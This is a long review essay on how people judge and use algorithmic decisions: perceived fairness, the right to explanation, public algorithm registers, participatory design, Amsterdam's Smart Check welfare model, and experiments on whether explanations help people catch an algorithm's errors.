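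People judge an algorithm partly by whether it favours them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, described an algorithm to online workers and told them whether it had decided in their favour. A favourable result raised their fairness ratings more than a description of strong bias against certain groups lowered them. Applicants who got a loan are therefore poor judges of whether the lender's formula is fair. However, *Developing a Fair Online Recruitment Framework Based on Job-seekers’ Fairness Concerns* (2025) cites research in which applicants thought algorithmic recruitment was unfair even when it favoured them, in some cases because they felt it could not recognise what was unique about them.

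Who an algorithm harms also matters. In *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, Pierson (2017) asked people about software that recommends courses to students. Women were less willing than men to let the software consider gender if it would then recommend fewer science courses to female students. Since most programmers are men, a team that relies on its own sense of fairness may misjudge what the public will accept.

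The evidence about who built a system is less direct. Stoyanovich and colleagues suggest that people prefer programmers from their own group, which is plausible but applies a finding about how people treat one another to software. The experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer. They also varied how the algorithm was developed, and some of these details changed how much a favourable result swayed people, but they did not test whether it mattered if the programmer came from a person's own group.

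People are also more forgiving of software that discriminates than of people who do. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies about companies that treated women unfairly in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible, because they didn't think it was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company legally liable. This is a problem for laws that rely on public pressure, since the same impact ratio may cause less anger when it comes from a program than from a manager.

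Some people see algorithms as protection against discrimination. *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2021) reports seven studies in which people expected algorithms to discriminate less than humans. Those who thought they might face discrimination were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them. Algorithms may in fact discriminate less, unless they learned from biased decisions.

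People don't want machines to make certain decisions, however well the machines perform. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) examined life-and-death choices in medicine, law, driving and the military. Across nine studies, people preferred humans to decide, even when the machine's decision turned out well. They thought machines can't fully think or feel. They objected less when the machine only gave advice. Americans make a similar distinction about hiring. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 71% opposed letting AI make the final decision, while 41% opposed letting it review applications.

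A label can't overcome this kind of objection, because the people who object aren't missing information about the algorithm. To address the objection, a lender would have to change who makes the decision.

### Testing whether people understand

Researchers can test an explanation by asking readers to apply it to a new case. Asking whether they understood it is easier but less reliable, because people can feel that they understand a rule and still apply it wrongly. After reading about the invented lender, a participant might have to say whether it would approve someone with an income of 3,000 euros, a debt ratio of 30%, no missed payments and four years in the job. The correct answer is yes, with a score of +0.7. Researchers can also ask people to restate the rule in their own words or to say what would change the result.

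Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) used several of these methods in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*. They began with demographic parity, a rule that requires groups to succeed at equal rates. If 30% of applicants are women, for example, 30% of the offers must go to women. Local Law 144's impact ratio measures how far an employer is from parity, so the study is a fair guide to how well the public could understand the city's audits.

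In the first part, 147 people read about the rule in one of three settings (prizes for school art projects, awards for employees, or hiring). They then answered questions that required them to apply it, such as whether a given set of offers complied. They also explained the rule in their own words and gave their opinion of it. Some participants answered according to their own idea of fairness instead of the rule, and they tended to score worse.

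The second part tested 349 people on hiring only, each with one of four rules. The rules were demographic parity, equal rejection rates for qualified men and women, equal offer rates for unqualified men and women, and a combination of the last two. The rule about rejecting qualified people was significantly harder to understand than the others, even though many would consider it closer to what fairness in hiring means. People with more education understood the rules better.

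Participants who understood a rule poorly were less likely to dislike it. The researchers didn't vary how well people understood the rule, so this doesn't prove that understanding a rule makes people more critical of it. But an organisation that publishes a fairness rule and hears no objections shouldn't assume that people agree with it.

The format of an explanation also matters. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested different explanations of a university admissions algorithm on 199 people. Participants understood the algorithm better if they could see its inner workings, and better still if they could change an applicant's details and watch the result, although this took them longer. A few what-if queries might therefore help a refused applicant more than another page of text.

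### The British register

Before the British government designed its own system of disclosure, it asked members of the public what they would want to know. BritainThinks recruited 36 people from across the UK for *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), and 32 of them took part to the end. They discussed the use of algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing over about four weeks in April and May 2021. Hardly any had known that public bodies used algorithms, apart from a few who remembered the one that set exam grades in 2020.

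The participants wanted public bodies to make every category of information available somewhere, including the data, the risks and the technical details. But they didn't expect to read it themselves unless something went wrong, and they assumed that journalists and researchers would check it for them. This is a reasonable division of labour, because people who never read the information still benefit if a reporter finds a fault in it.

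In the final phase, participants designed prototypes with two tiers. The first would tell people directly, perhaps by letter or on a sign, that a public body was using an algorithm, why it was using it, and how to ask a question. The second would put all other information on a website. Participants thought the first tier mattered most where a mistake was likely or would do serious harm, so people should get more notice of an algorithm used by the police than of one used in a car park. The sample was small and participants were predicting their own behaviour, but their prediction that few people would look up the information is plausible.

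The government adopted this structure in November 2021 in its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, with a short plain description and a longer technical record for each tool. Publication was voluntary at first, and few bodies took part. In February 2024 the government announced that publication would become mandatory for central departments. Nine months later, The Guardian reported that no department had registered a tool since the announcement. Publication then picked up, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records as of January 2025. For years, then, the experts whom the 2021 participants had been content to rely on had very few records to read.

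## Agency over decisions and over the systems that make them

Accepting an algorithmic decision knowingly, planning around it, challenging it and shaping the system behind it are different abilities, and explanations help with some more than others. Many people nonetheless see explanations as a way to restore the agency that algorithmic decisions take away, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) observe in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*.

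A clear letter is enough for an applicant to learn that five missed payments put a loan out of reach, accept this, stop applying and look for a cheaper car. To plan, the applicant also needs the rule to stay stable, and to challenge the refusal, they need someone with the power to reverse it. To shape the system, for example by persuading the lender to stop counting years in a job, people need access to choices that the lender usually makes before anyone applies.

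People can have one of these abilities without the others. SCHUFA's customers can plan around its published points, but they have no say in what earns a point.

### The case for a right to explanation

Philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) makes the most detailed argument that explanations protect agency. She bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, in which people put their interests to those who make the rules (shaping), adapt their behaviour to the rules to get what they want (planning), and hold decision makers to account for mistakes and unfairness (challenging).

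Rights restrict what other people may do, so Vredenburgh thinks a right needs a strong defence. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and cost no more than people could reasonably be asked to bear. Her argument therefore needs four premises:

1. Institutions that have power over people who can't avoid them are fair and legitimate only if those people can advocate for themselves.
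2. Opaque rules threaten this ability.
3. Explanations protect it better than other information does.
4. Decision makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

The first premise is about power. Someone can leave a chess club with baffling rules, but can hardly do without work, credit or benefits. Punishing people is fair only if they had a chance to obey the rules, and a competition for jobs is fair only if the candidates are about equally able to find out what counts. To support the second premise, Vredenburgh cites teachers in Washington, D.C., who couldn't find anyone to explain the computed performance score their school system used in deciding whom to fire. She adds that bureaucracies were opaque long before they used algorithms, so the right would apply to them too.

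The third premise is harder to defend, because evidence of unfairness might serve people as well as an explanation. Kyle Behm, a job seeker with bipolar disorder, never got an explanation. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people don't have a father who is a lawyer. A candidate who learns that an employer rejected them over their credit score may not know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it. To challenge or influence a rule, people need to know both the rule and the main reasons for it, which amounts to a justification. To plan, they need to know what generally causes the result that the rule rewards, such as what helps borrowers repay.

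The fourth premise raises a dilemma. A general explanation costs little to provide but may be useless to the person who gets it, while one tailored to each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules, but would give people free access to experts to help them use it. Welfare caseworkers used to provide this kind of help. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing.

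Knowing the general rule a system follows can help people spot mistakes in individual cases. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging gives them an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so the system calculates that they owe money. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see what was wrong without knowing how the software had processed their own file.

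The kind of explanation Vredenburgh demands depends on what a system hands out. For punishments or entitlements, she would rule out opaque methods that leave people unable to learn how to follow the rules. For benefits such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough if it leaves all candidates equally well informed. She also accepts that an explanation can't help people overturn a decision if there is no appeals process.

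### Objections to the right

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people need. She argues that in complex systems it may be impossible to find the factors that made a difference to a decision. People also often want reasons, which she says a machine doesn't have. An applicant who learns that a short loan history led to a refusal may want to know whether the lender sees this as a sign of irresponsibility or just prefers rich customers. She also thinks a right to explanation would subject companies to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced, so the case for it would have to be very strong.

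The first objection is weaker for loan decisions than for many others, because counterfactuals can identify such factors even in a model that nobody can understand. However, somebody still has to choose which factors to report.

Vredenburgh wants reasons from the decision maker, not the machine. The lender's staff chose to predict repayment and set the threshold at 50%, and they can be asked to defend both choices. Taylor allows that an algorithm may reflect its owner's reasons, but notes that companies often keep these secret too. That describes the problem well, but a law can require a company to disclose its reasons, as long as those reasons exist. American lenders already have to explain refusals by both loan officers and software, so at least a modest version of the right to an explanation is feasible.

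Taylor would judge systems by their outcomes instead. If a lender's decisions consistently favour the rich, people can object without knowing how the model works. This is a good way to find patterns, but an applicant wouldn't learn from it that their file contains a stranger's missed payment. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well information about outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

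Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a right to an explanation is usually unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. They also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies in other areas.

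Nobody has measured how rare these cases are. Some of the American patients whose insurers wrongly refused them treatment might have found the mistake in their own records, so a wrong decision isn't always a reason to require an explanation. But patients may need to know which rule the insurer applied before they can tell which record matters. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, makes a similar point about reasoning. Someone may agree with all the facts used in a decision and still think they were combined badly, and access to data and accuracy figures won't help them argue that.

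A newer objection concerns decisions whose criteria nobody can fix in advance. Cordasco and Véliz argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026) that self-advocacy requires true and independently checkable explanations, and that in these settings both requirements conflict with making accurate decisions. A company hiring its first head of design, for example, may discover what it wants only by meeting the candidates, and might choose worse if it had to commit to a checkable list beforehand. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still justify detailed explanations in particular cases.

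This is a serious problem for a right that covers every job application. It matters less for loans and welfare, where the decision maker has usually settled its criteria before anyone applies. Vredenburgh's argument supports at least a modest right in those cases to know the general rule and the main reasons for it, and to get some help in using them.

### What individual agency leaves out

Even people with excellent explanations may gain little control over the system. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* distinguishes power to achieve one's aims from power over other people. A counterfactual explanation can give someone more power to achieve their aims while also giving the organisation more power over them. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency whose algorithm tells parents what would let them keep their child, such as treatment for a mental illness or a move to another home. This would help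 parents get the result they wanted, but few would dare to refuse, so the state would gain power over how they lived. They also couldn't check whether its advice made sense.

Caseworkers can put parents under the same pressure. Pamuk answers that parents can question a caseworker, and that a human's advice is more likely to make sense to them. The first difference would shrink if the agency gave parents somebody to talk to. But even then, parents would be bargaining over how to satisfy a rule the agency had set.

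Some harms are also invisible in any single decision. When the pandemic cancelled British school exams in 2020, the government used an algorithm that relied partly on each school's past results. If nobody at a school had received the top grade in physics in recent years, its best student might miss out on it however good they were. A student could be given a true counterfactual explanation that they would have done better with a higher rank in their class or at a school with better past results. That would suggest a shortcoming in the student or the school, but the objection was to how the government distributed grades across the country.

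Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and Pamuk reports that good students at large state schools lost the most. The government said it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. Pamuk thinks this explanation helped the public connect the unfair pattern with the people who had chosen those aims. After protests, the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

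Pamuk therefore wants governments to justify whole systems in public by explaining what they are trying to optimise, how they trained the model, and who gains and loses from it. The exam case supports this, but people could organise around it unusually easily because hundreds of thousands of families received their results on the same day and could compare them. Applicants refused by a lender don't know one another, so they might need an auditor to find a pattern in the refusals, and then some way to act on it together.

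### A voice in the process or a say in the result

Psychologists were studying how much control people want over decisions decades before these debates. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), John Thibaut and Laurens Walker compared ways of settling legal disputes. They distinguished process control, or control over the evidence and arguments the decision maker hears, from control over the decision itself, now often called outcome control. A defendant who chooses which witnesses to call has process control, while the judge controls the outcome. In their experiments, people tended to prefer procedures that let the two sides present their own cases, even though someone else decided.

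People value process control partly because it helps them get a fair result, as Thibaut and Walker thought, but that can't be the only reason. In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), students could comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, afterwards, or not at all. Those who commented too late to change anything still considered the procedure fairer than those who couldn't comment did, though less fair than those who commented beforehand. The result is encouraging for anyone who designs a complaints process, but it also means an organisation could make people feel better treated by inviting comments it has no intention of using.

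*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested how much control over an outcome people need before they will rely on an algorithm. The 288 participants predicted school students' percentile scores on a maths test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When using the model meant accepting its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

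A second study found that the size of the adjustment hardly mattered. About 70% of people chose the model whether they could change its forecasts by 10, 5 or only 2 percentiles, compared with just under half of those who couldn't change them at all. So a little control was enough for most participants to accept an imperfect algorithm. But they were making predictions about strangers. A refused applicant might be less satisfied with being able to adjust their own score slightly, especially if the adjustment was too small to change the decision.

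In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) studied groups in a laboratory that used an algorithm to divide goods among their own members. The researchers explained the algorithm's standard of fairness, then showed everyone how the members' preferences had led to the division, and finally let the group change the division. Each participant went through all the stages and rated the fairness of the division along the way.

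Explaining the standard didn't make the division seem fairer. Showing how preferences had led to the result had mixed effects, and an invented example suggests why. Ana and Ben each spread 100 points over three items:

| Item | Ana's points | Ben's points | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 50 | 60 | Ben |
| Crackers | 30 | 10 | Ana |
| Juice | 20 | 30 | Ana |

Ana values both shares at 50 points, while Ben values his own at 60 and hers at 40. The division therefore meets a common standard of fairness, that nobody should prefer another person's share. The table explains the division accurately, but seeing it may give Ana a new reason to complain, because it shows that Ben got 60 points' worth and she got only 50.

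Groups consistently saw the division as fairer when they could change it. They could take account of facts the algorithm didn't have, such as that one member already had apples at home. Trying to improve the division also showed them how hard it was to please everyone. A bank can't let applicants vote on who gets a loan, so this finding may not apply to decisions in which strangers compete or one side holds the money.

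People do want some of this flexibility from institutions, though. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants thought AI applied rigid criteria and was poor at morally complex judgements. They felt it lacked what the paper calls "negotiability", the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system. However, confident people with time to argue may get more out of negotiation than others do.

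### How a food charity's stakeholders built its algorithm

Outcome control changes one result at a time. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to give people control over the decision rule itself. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from donors such as grocery shops to organisations that feed people in need. A dispatcher had to choose which organisation would receive each donation. A nearby organisation saves the volunteer's time, but one further away may serve a poorer neighbourhood.

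Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff helped to build the algorithm. Participants first discussed which factors should count, such as travel time, local poverty, access to food shops and how long an organisation had waited since its last donation. They then compared pairs of possible recipients and chose which should get the food. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each factor. The method resembles the invented lender's, except that the training data were a person's judgements about what ought to happen.

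Participants could also write their own rules by assigning points to each factor. They compared the two models and chose the one that represented them better. The comparison let them check whether their general principles matched their decisions in particular cases. For example, someone might say that poverty matters most but keep choosing the shorter drive.

When a donation came in, each person's model ranked the possible recipients, and the program combined the rankings using the Borda count. With three recipients, this method gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the weight to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

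These weights matter a great deal. Suppose the staff and recipient models rank a distant, poor organisation first, a middling one second and a nearby, better-off one third, while the volunteer and donor models have the opposite order:

| Recipient | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and poor | 2 × (0.46 + 0.24) | 1.4 |
| Middling | 1 × (0.46 + 0.24 + 0.19 + 0.11) | 1.0 |
| Nearby and better off | 2 × (0.19 + 0.11) | 0.6 |

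The distant organisation wins clearly. If all four groups had equal weights, the recipients would tie at one point each.

The researchers tested the algorithm on the charity's past donations. It would have sent more food to organisations in areas with greater need than the dispatchers did, without making the trips longer overall. Building the algorithm had also revealed inconsistencies in how the staff made decisions. Participants felt that their models represented them, and many came to see the process as fairer.

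This is much stronger evidence of agency than a feeling of having been heard, because different answers would have sent the food somewhere else. But the project was small, everyone in it wanted the food to reach people who needed it, and the test replayed old donations instead of measuring the effects of new ones. The algorithm also only made recommendations, and the dispatcher made the final decision. A lender would have much more to lose by giving a vote to borrowers who wanted a lower threshold.

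### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built an algorithm called Smart Check to decide which applications for social assistance to investigate. According to the city's algorithm register, it learned from historical cases and used 15 data points to label each application as worth investigating or not. An employee then checked the label. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type that people can read, and used no sensitive characteristics, according to the blog post *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*.

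Even with sensitive characteristics left out, the model unfairly singled out migrants and men in tests, so the city adjusted the weight of its training records. In an invented example of one common way to do this, investigators had marked 60 of 100 migrants and 40 of 100 other people as suspicious. The programmer counts each suspicious migrant as 50/60 of a record, or about 0.83, and each suspicious person in the other group as 50/40, or 1.25. After a matching adjustment to the remaining records, half of each group counts as suspicious. The model is then less likely to treat features common among migrants as warning signs.

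This corrects only the imbalance that the programmer looked for in records of past applicants. It doesn't guarantee equal treatment of women and men, or of next year's applicants.

The city also consulted the Participatieraad, a citizen council that represented people on benefits, and its members objected to the project. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform, they worried about bias and the use of personal data, and identified variables that could lead to discrimination. The developers made changes in response and went ahead with a pilot on real applications from April to July 2023.

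Accounts of the pilot's results conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam describes them as positive on the measures the project had chosen, while MIT Technology Review reports that officials found Smart Check neither fair nor effective. According to Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, some biases remained, including one against women, and this led the city to scrap the system. The accounts of its fairness could all be accurate if the project's measures didn't capture the bias against women, but they would still disagree about whether the system worked.

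Even with a readable model, a woman on benefits couldn't have learned from her own case that Smart Check was biased against women. Detecting the bias required the pilot's results for many applications, and someone with the power to stop the project then had to act on them.

The Participatieraad didn't have that power. It could get variables changed, but its objections didn't prevent the pilot. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the decision to end Smart Check was the city council's, and the council had similar concerns to the Participatieraad. The people on benefits got the result they had argued for because elected politicians came to agree with them. If the politicians had been satisfied with the pilot, the city could have continued even after consulting everyone properly.

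In Pittsburgh, by contrast, the program had to count the votes generated by participants' models. But that method only lets people influence how an algorithm ranks options. A veto or an election would better serve someone who thinks a city shouldn't score benefit applicants at all, because they can't express that view by choosing weights for 15 data points.

Amsterdam City Council abolished the Participatieraad on 24 January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly. People on benefits therefore can't rely on the Participatieraad to examine the city's next algorithm.

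## How explanations change the judgement of people who use algorithms

When Amsterdam tested Smart Check, an employee checked the label that the software gave each application. Many loan officers, doctors and recruiters work similarly, seeing an algorithm's output but making the decision themselves. Researchers have often tested whether explanations help people notice when the output is wrong, and the results have been mostly disappointing.

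### Following the output at the right times

Appropriate reliance means following an algorithm's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People overrely on the algorithm when they follow a wrong output and underrely when they reject a right one. In an invented example, loan officers decide 100 applications for which researchers know the right answer, and the algorithm gets 80 right.

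| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed, of 80 | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong outputs followed, of 20 | 6 | 16 |
| All outputs followed | 66 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 14 = 74 | 64 + 4 = 68 |

With explanations, the officers follow 14 more outputs and make six more mistakes. A bank that tracked only how often its officers agreed with the algorithm would see a rise from 66% to 80% and might think the explanations were helping. Both groups also do worse than they would by following every output, which would get 80 decisions right. People improve on an algorithm only if they reject more wrong outputs than right ones, and the officers without explanations reject 14 wrong ones and 20 right ones.

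Agreement is also a poor measure because an officer who would have refused the applicant anyway hasn't relied on the algorithm. Many researchers therefore ask people for a decision before showing them the output, and for another one afterwards. They can then count how often people who were wrong at first switched to a correct output, and how often people who were right at first resisted an incorrect one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that about half used measures of this kind. But 20 of the 22 recruited novices, so we know much less about professionals.

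### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known early test, a set of four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model's formula used either two or eight features, and some participants could see it while others saw only the predictions. In the two-feature version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot added $1,000. The predictions for ordinary apartments were the same in every version, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

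In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the prediction most accurately, so they had understood the model. Following it would have made their own estimates more accurate, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price far too high. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the country, had the same result.

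Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people busy with the formula's numbers overlooked the apartment's unusual mix of rooms. Their other two experiments support this. The difference between the formula and the black box disappeared when people estimated the prices before seeing the model, and also when a message pointed out the unusual mix. Even then, seeing the formula didn't make people better at correcting the model.

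The formula did help the researchers, who used it to work out which apartment would fool the model. This fits Rudin's experience with New York's electrical grid, where reading the models helped a team find errors in its data. A developer with days to study a formula can do more with it than a loan officer who has ten minutes for each application.

### The small average benefit of explanations

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles in which people had to choose between answers. The size of an effect is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by how much individuals typically vary:

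effect = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

| AI advice with explanations, compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, people with advice and explanations get about five more answers in a hundred right than people with no help. Most of that gain comes from the advice, and adding explanations accounts for less than one of the five extra correct answers.

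Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias on criteria such as whether the researchers had assigned people to groups at random and whether they had excluded participants afterwards. In the comparison with AI advice alone, the effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, and the confidence interval included zero. Only four studies had a high risk, so the 0.28 is uncertain, but the differences between the three groups were larger than chance would easily explain. The comparison with people who had no help showed no such pattern.

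The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Lists of how much each feature contributed had an effect of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these figures are too uncertain to rank.

An average effect close to zero could also hide harm to some people. Suppose an algorithm is right in 90 cases out of 100, and explanations lead users to follow two more of its right outputs and two more of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy stays the same, which may satisfy the bank, but the extra mistakes affect people the algorithm misjudged, such as an applicant whose file includes a stranger's missed payment.

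### Recruiters who believed the chart

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) looked at right and wrong outputs separately. They asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants fitted an office job, using each applicant's CV and an algorithm's rating. Three of the algorithm's ratings were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had affected each of the algorithm's ratings.

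People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong ratings than people who didn't, even though the charts should have exposed the mistakes. In one case, the bars for the applicant's final grade and English pointed downwards, while the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. When the ratings were accurate, the charts made little difference. Participants with charts also felt they understood the algorithm better.

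The researchers had expected explanations to make wrong ratings more surprising, but saw no sign of this. They found the effect on people's own ratings in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming, although several earlier studies had found something similar. Participants still departed further from wrong ratings than from accurate ones, by an average of 27 points compared with 15. About 40% of them had experience as recruiters, which made no significant difference to the results.

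People may also stay close to a number just because they have seen it, which psychologists call anchoring. *From Opacity to Transparency* reports eight studies of algorithmic evaluation, mainly in job interviews. Interviewees felt more stress and presented themselves less honestly when an algorithm evaluated them instead of a person, and transparency largely removed both effects. But transparency towards interviewees couldn't correct for anchoring among the evaluators. Those who saw the algorithm's scores anchored on them and discounted their own judgement, even though the scores didn't distinguish honest from deceptive behaviour.

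*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* suggests that explanations might strengthen this pull, because a short list of reasons encourages people to look for evidence that fits the model's assessment, especially when they are in a hurry. A recruiter who reads that an applicant's experience is weak may notice the gaps in the CV and overlook the rest.

### When loan officers would rather not know

Explanations can also give people a good reason to reject an accurate prediction. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an algorithm's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. When explanations revealed that the algorithm marked down women or people who weren't white, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. A bank that judged its officers only by repayments would count these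 overrides as underreliance, but many people would say the participants were right to object. A measure of appropriate reliance therefore depends on what counts as a right decision.

The participants' objections also depended on their pay. When their bonuses depended on borrowers repaying their loans, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when the researchers described them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics, which suggests that they were avoiding evidence of discrimination they would have felt obliged to act on. If a bank pays its staff by results, few of them may look at the explanations it offers.

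### Experts and the effort of checking

Professionals might use explanations better than the novices studied in most experiments. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) argues this about domain experts, because they can check an explanation against what they know and overrule the algorithm if the two conflict. A doctor who knows about asthma could have caught the pneumonia model's mistake this way.

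However, experts also reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice from an AI, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis. Novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. In another study the paper cites, radiologists in two out of three departments found it so demanding to weigh the AI's results against their own that they began to ignore the AI's results, and an explanation would have given them even more to read.

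The effort needed to check an algorithm's output may explain why results vary so much. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the output took less effort than doing the task without help. A loan officer can check an explanation that names one missed payment against a bank statement in a minute, which is less work than assessing the application alone. Checking a chart of 250 criteria would probably not save any effort.

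### Making people think first

Some designs try to make people think about a case before they accept the output, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three of them. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer, a second had to click to see it, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. The table shows how often people picked the right one.

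| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Wrong suggestions with explanations badly hurt people's performance, and cognitive forcing undid slightly less than half of that harm. It hardly changed overall performance, though. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that the forcing groups did about five points worse than the explanation groups when the AI was right. The forcing groups also found the system more complex.

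A bank would have to decide whether catching more of the algorithm's mistakes was worth losing some of its good advice. Forcing designs don't always help people catch more mistakes, either. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which three of them failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations on psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) measured another weakness of deciding before seeing the AI's answer. Their participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one version, they saw its answer together with the photographs. In the other, they decided first, saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their minds.

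| Share of all decisions | Answer shown at once | Decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right answer | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no answer | – | 1.9% |
| All mistakes | 7.7% | 6.8% |

People who decided first were better at resisting the wrong answers they saw. But they sometimes made the same mistake as the AI on their own, and then nothing prompted them to reconsider. Including these cases, their decisions matched more of the AI's mistakes than before (2.8% against 2.1%). The difference in total mistakes was too small to be statistically reliable. Letting people choose when to see the AI's answer didn't improve overall accuracy either, because they tended to ask for it when they were unsure and then accept it, right or wrong.

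### Showing uncertainty or withholding advice

Showing the algorithm's uncertainty is easier for users than making them wait or decide twice, but there is little evidence that it works. In the meal experiment, some people saw explanations and, whenever the AI was unsure, how confident it was. They did no better than those who saw only explanations. Raees and Papangelis also list showing uncertainty among the remedies with no effect. Kokje and colleagues added a percentage for how similar the two faces were, which didn't reduce mistakes.

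An AI could also withhold advice in some cases. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this on people making personal finance decisions. Those who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received when the AI sometimes gave none, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own views. Those less confident in their expertise tended to accept less. A bank might therefore benefit from withholding some advice from veteran loan officers, but do worse if it did the same with new ones. The experiment included only sound advice, so it didn't test whether withholding some advice would help people resist bad advice.

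Encouraging people to question the algorithm may help more than any of these designs. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were prompted to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. These were professionals at work, unlike the participants in most of the other studies. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also found that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. Both remedies are easy to introduce, though officers who hear the same warning every day may stop noticing it.

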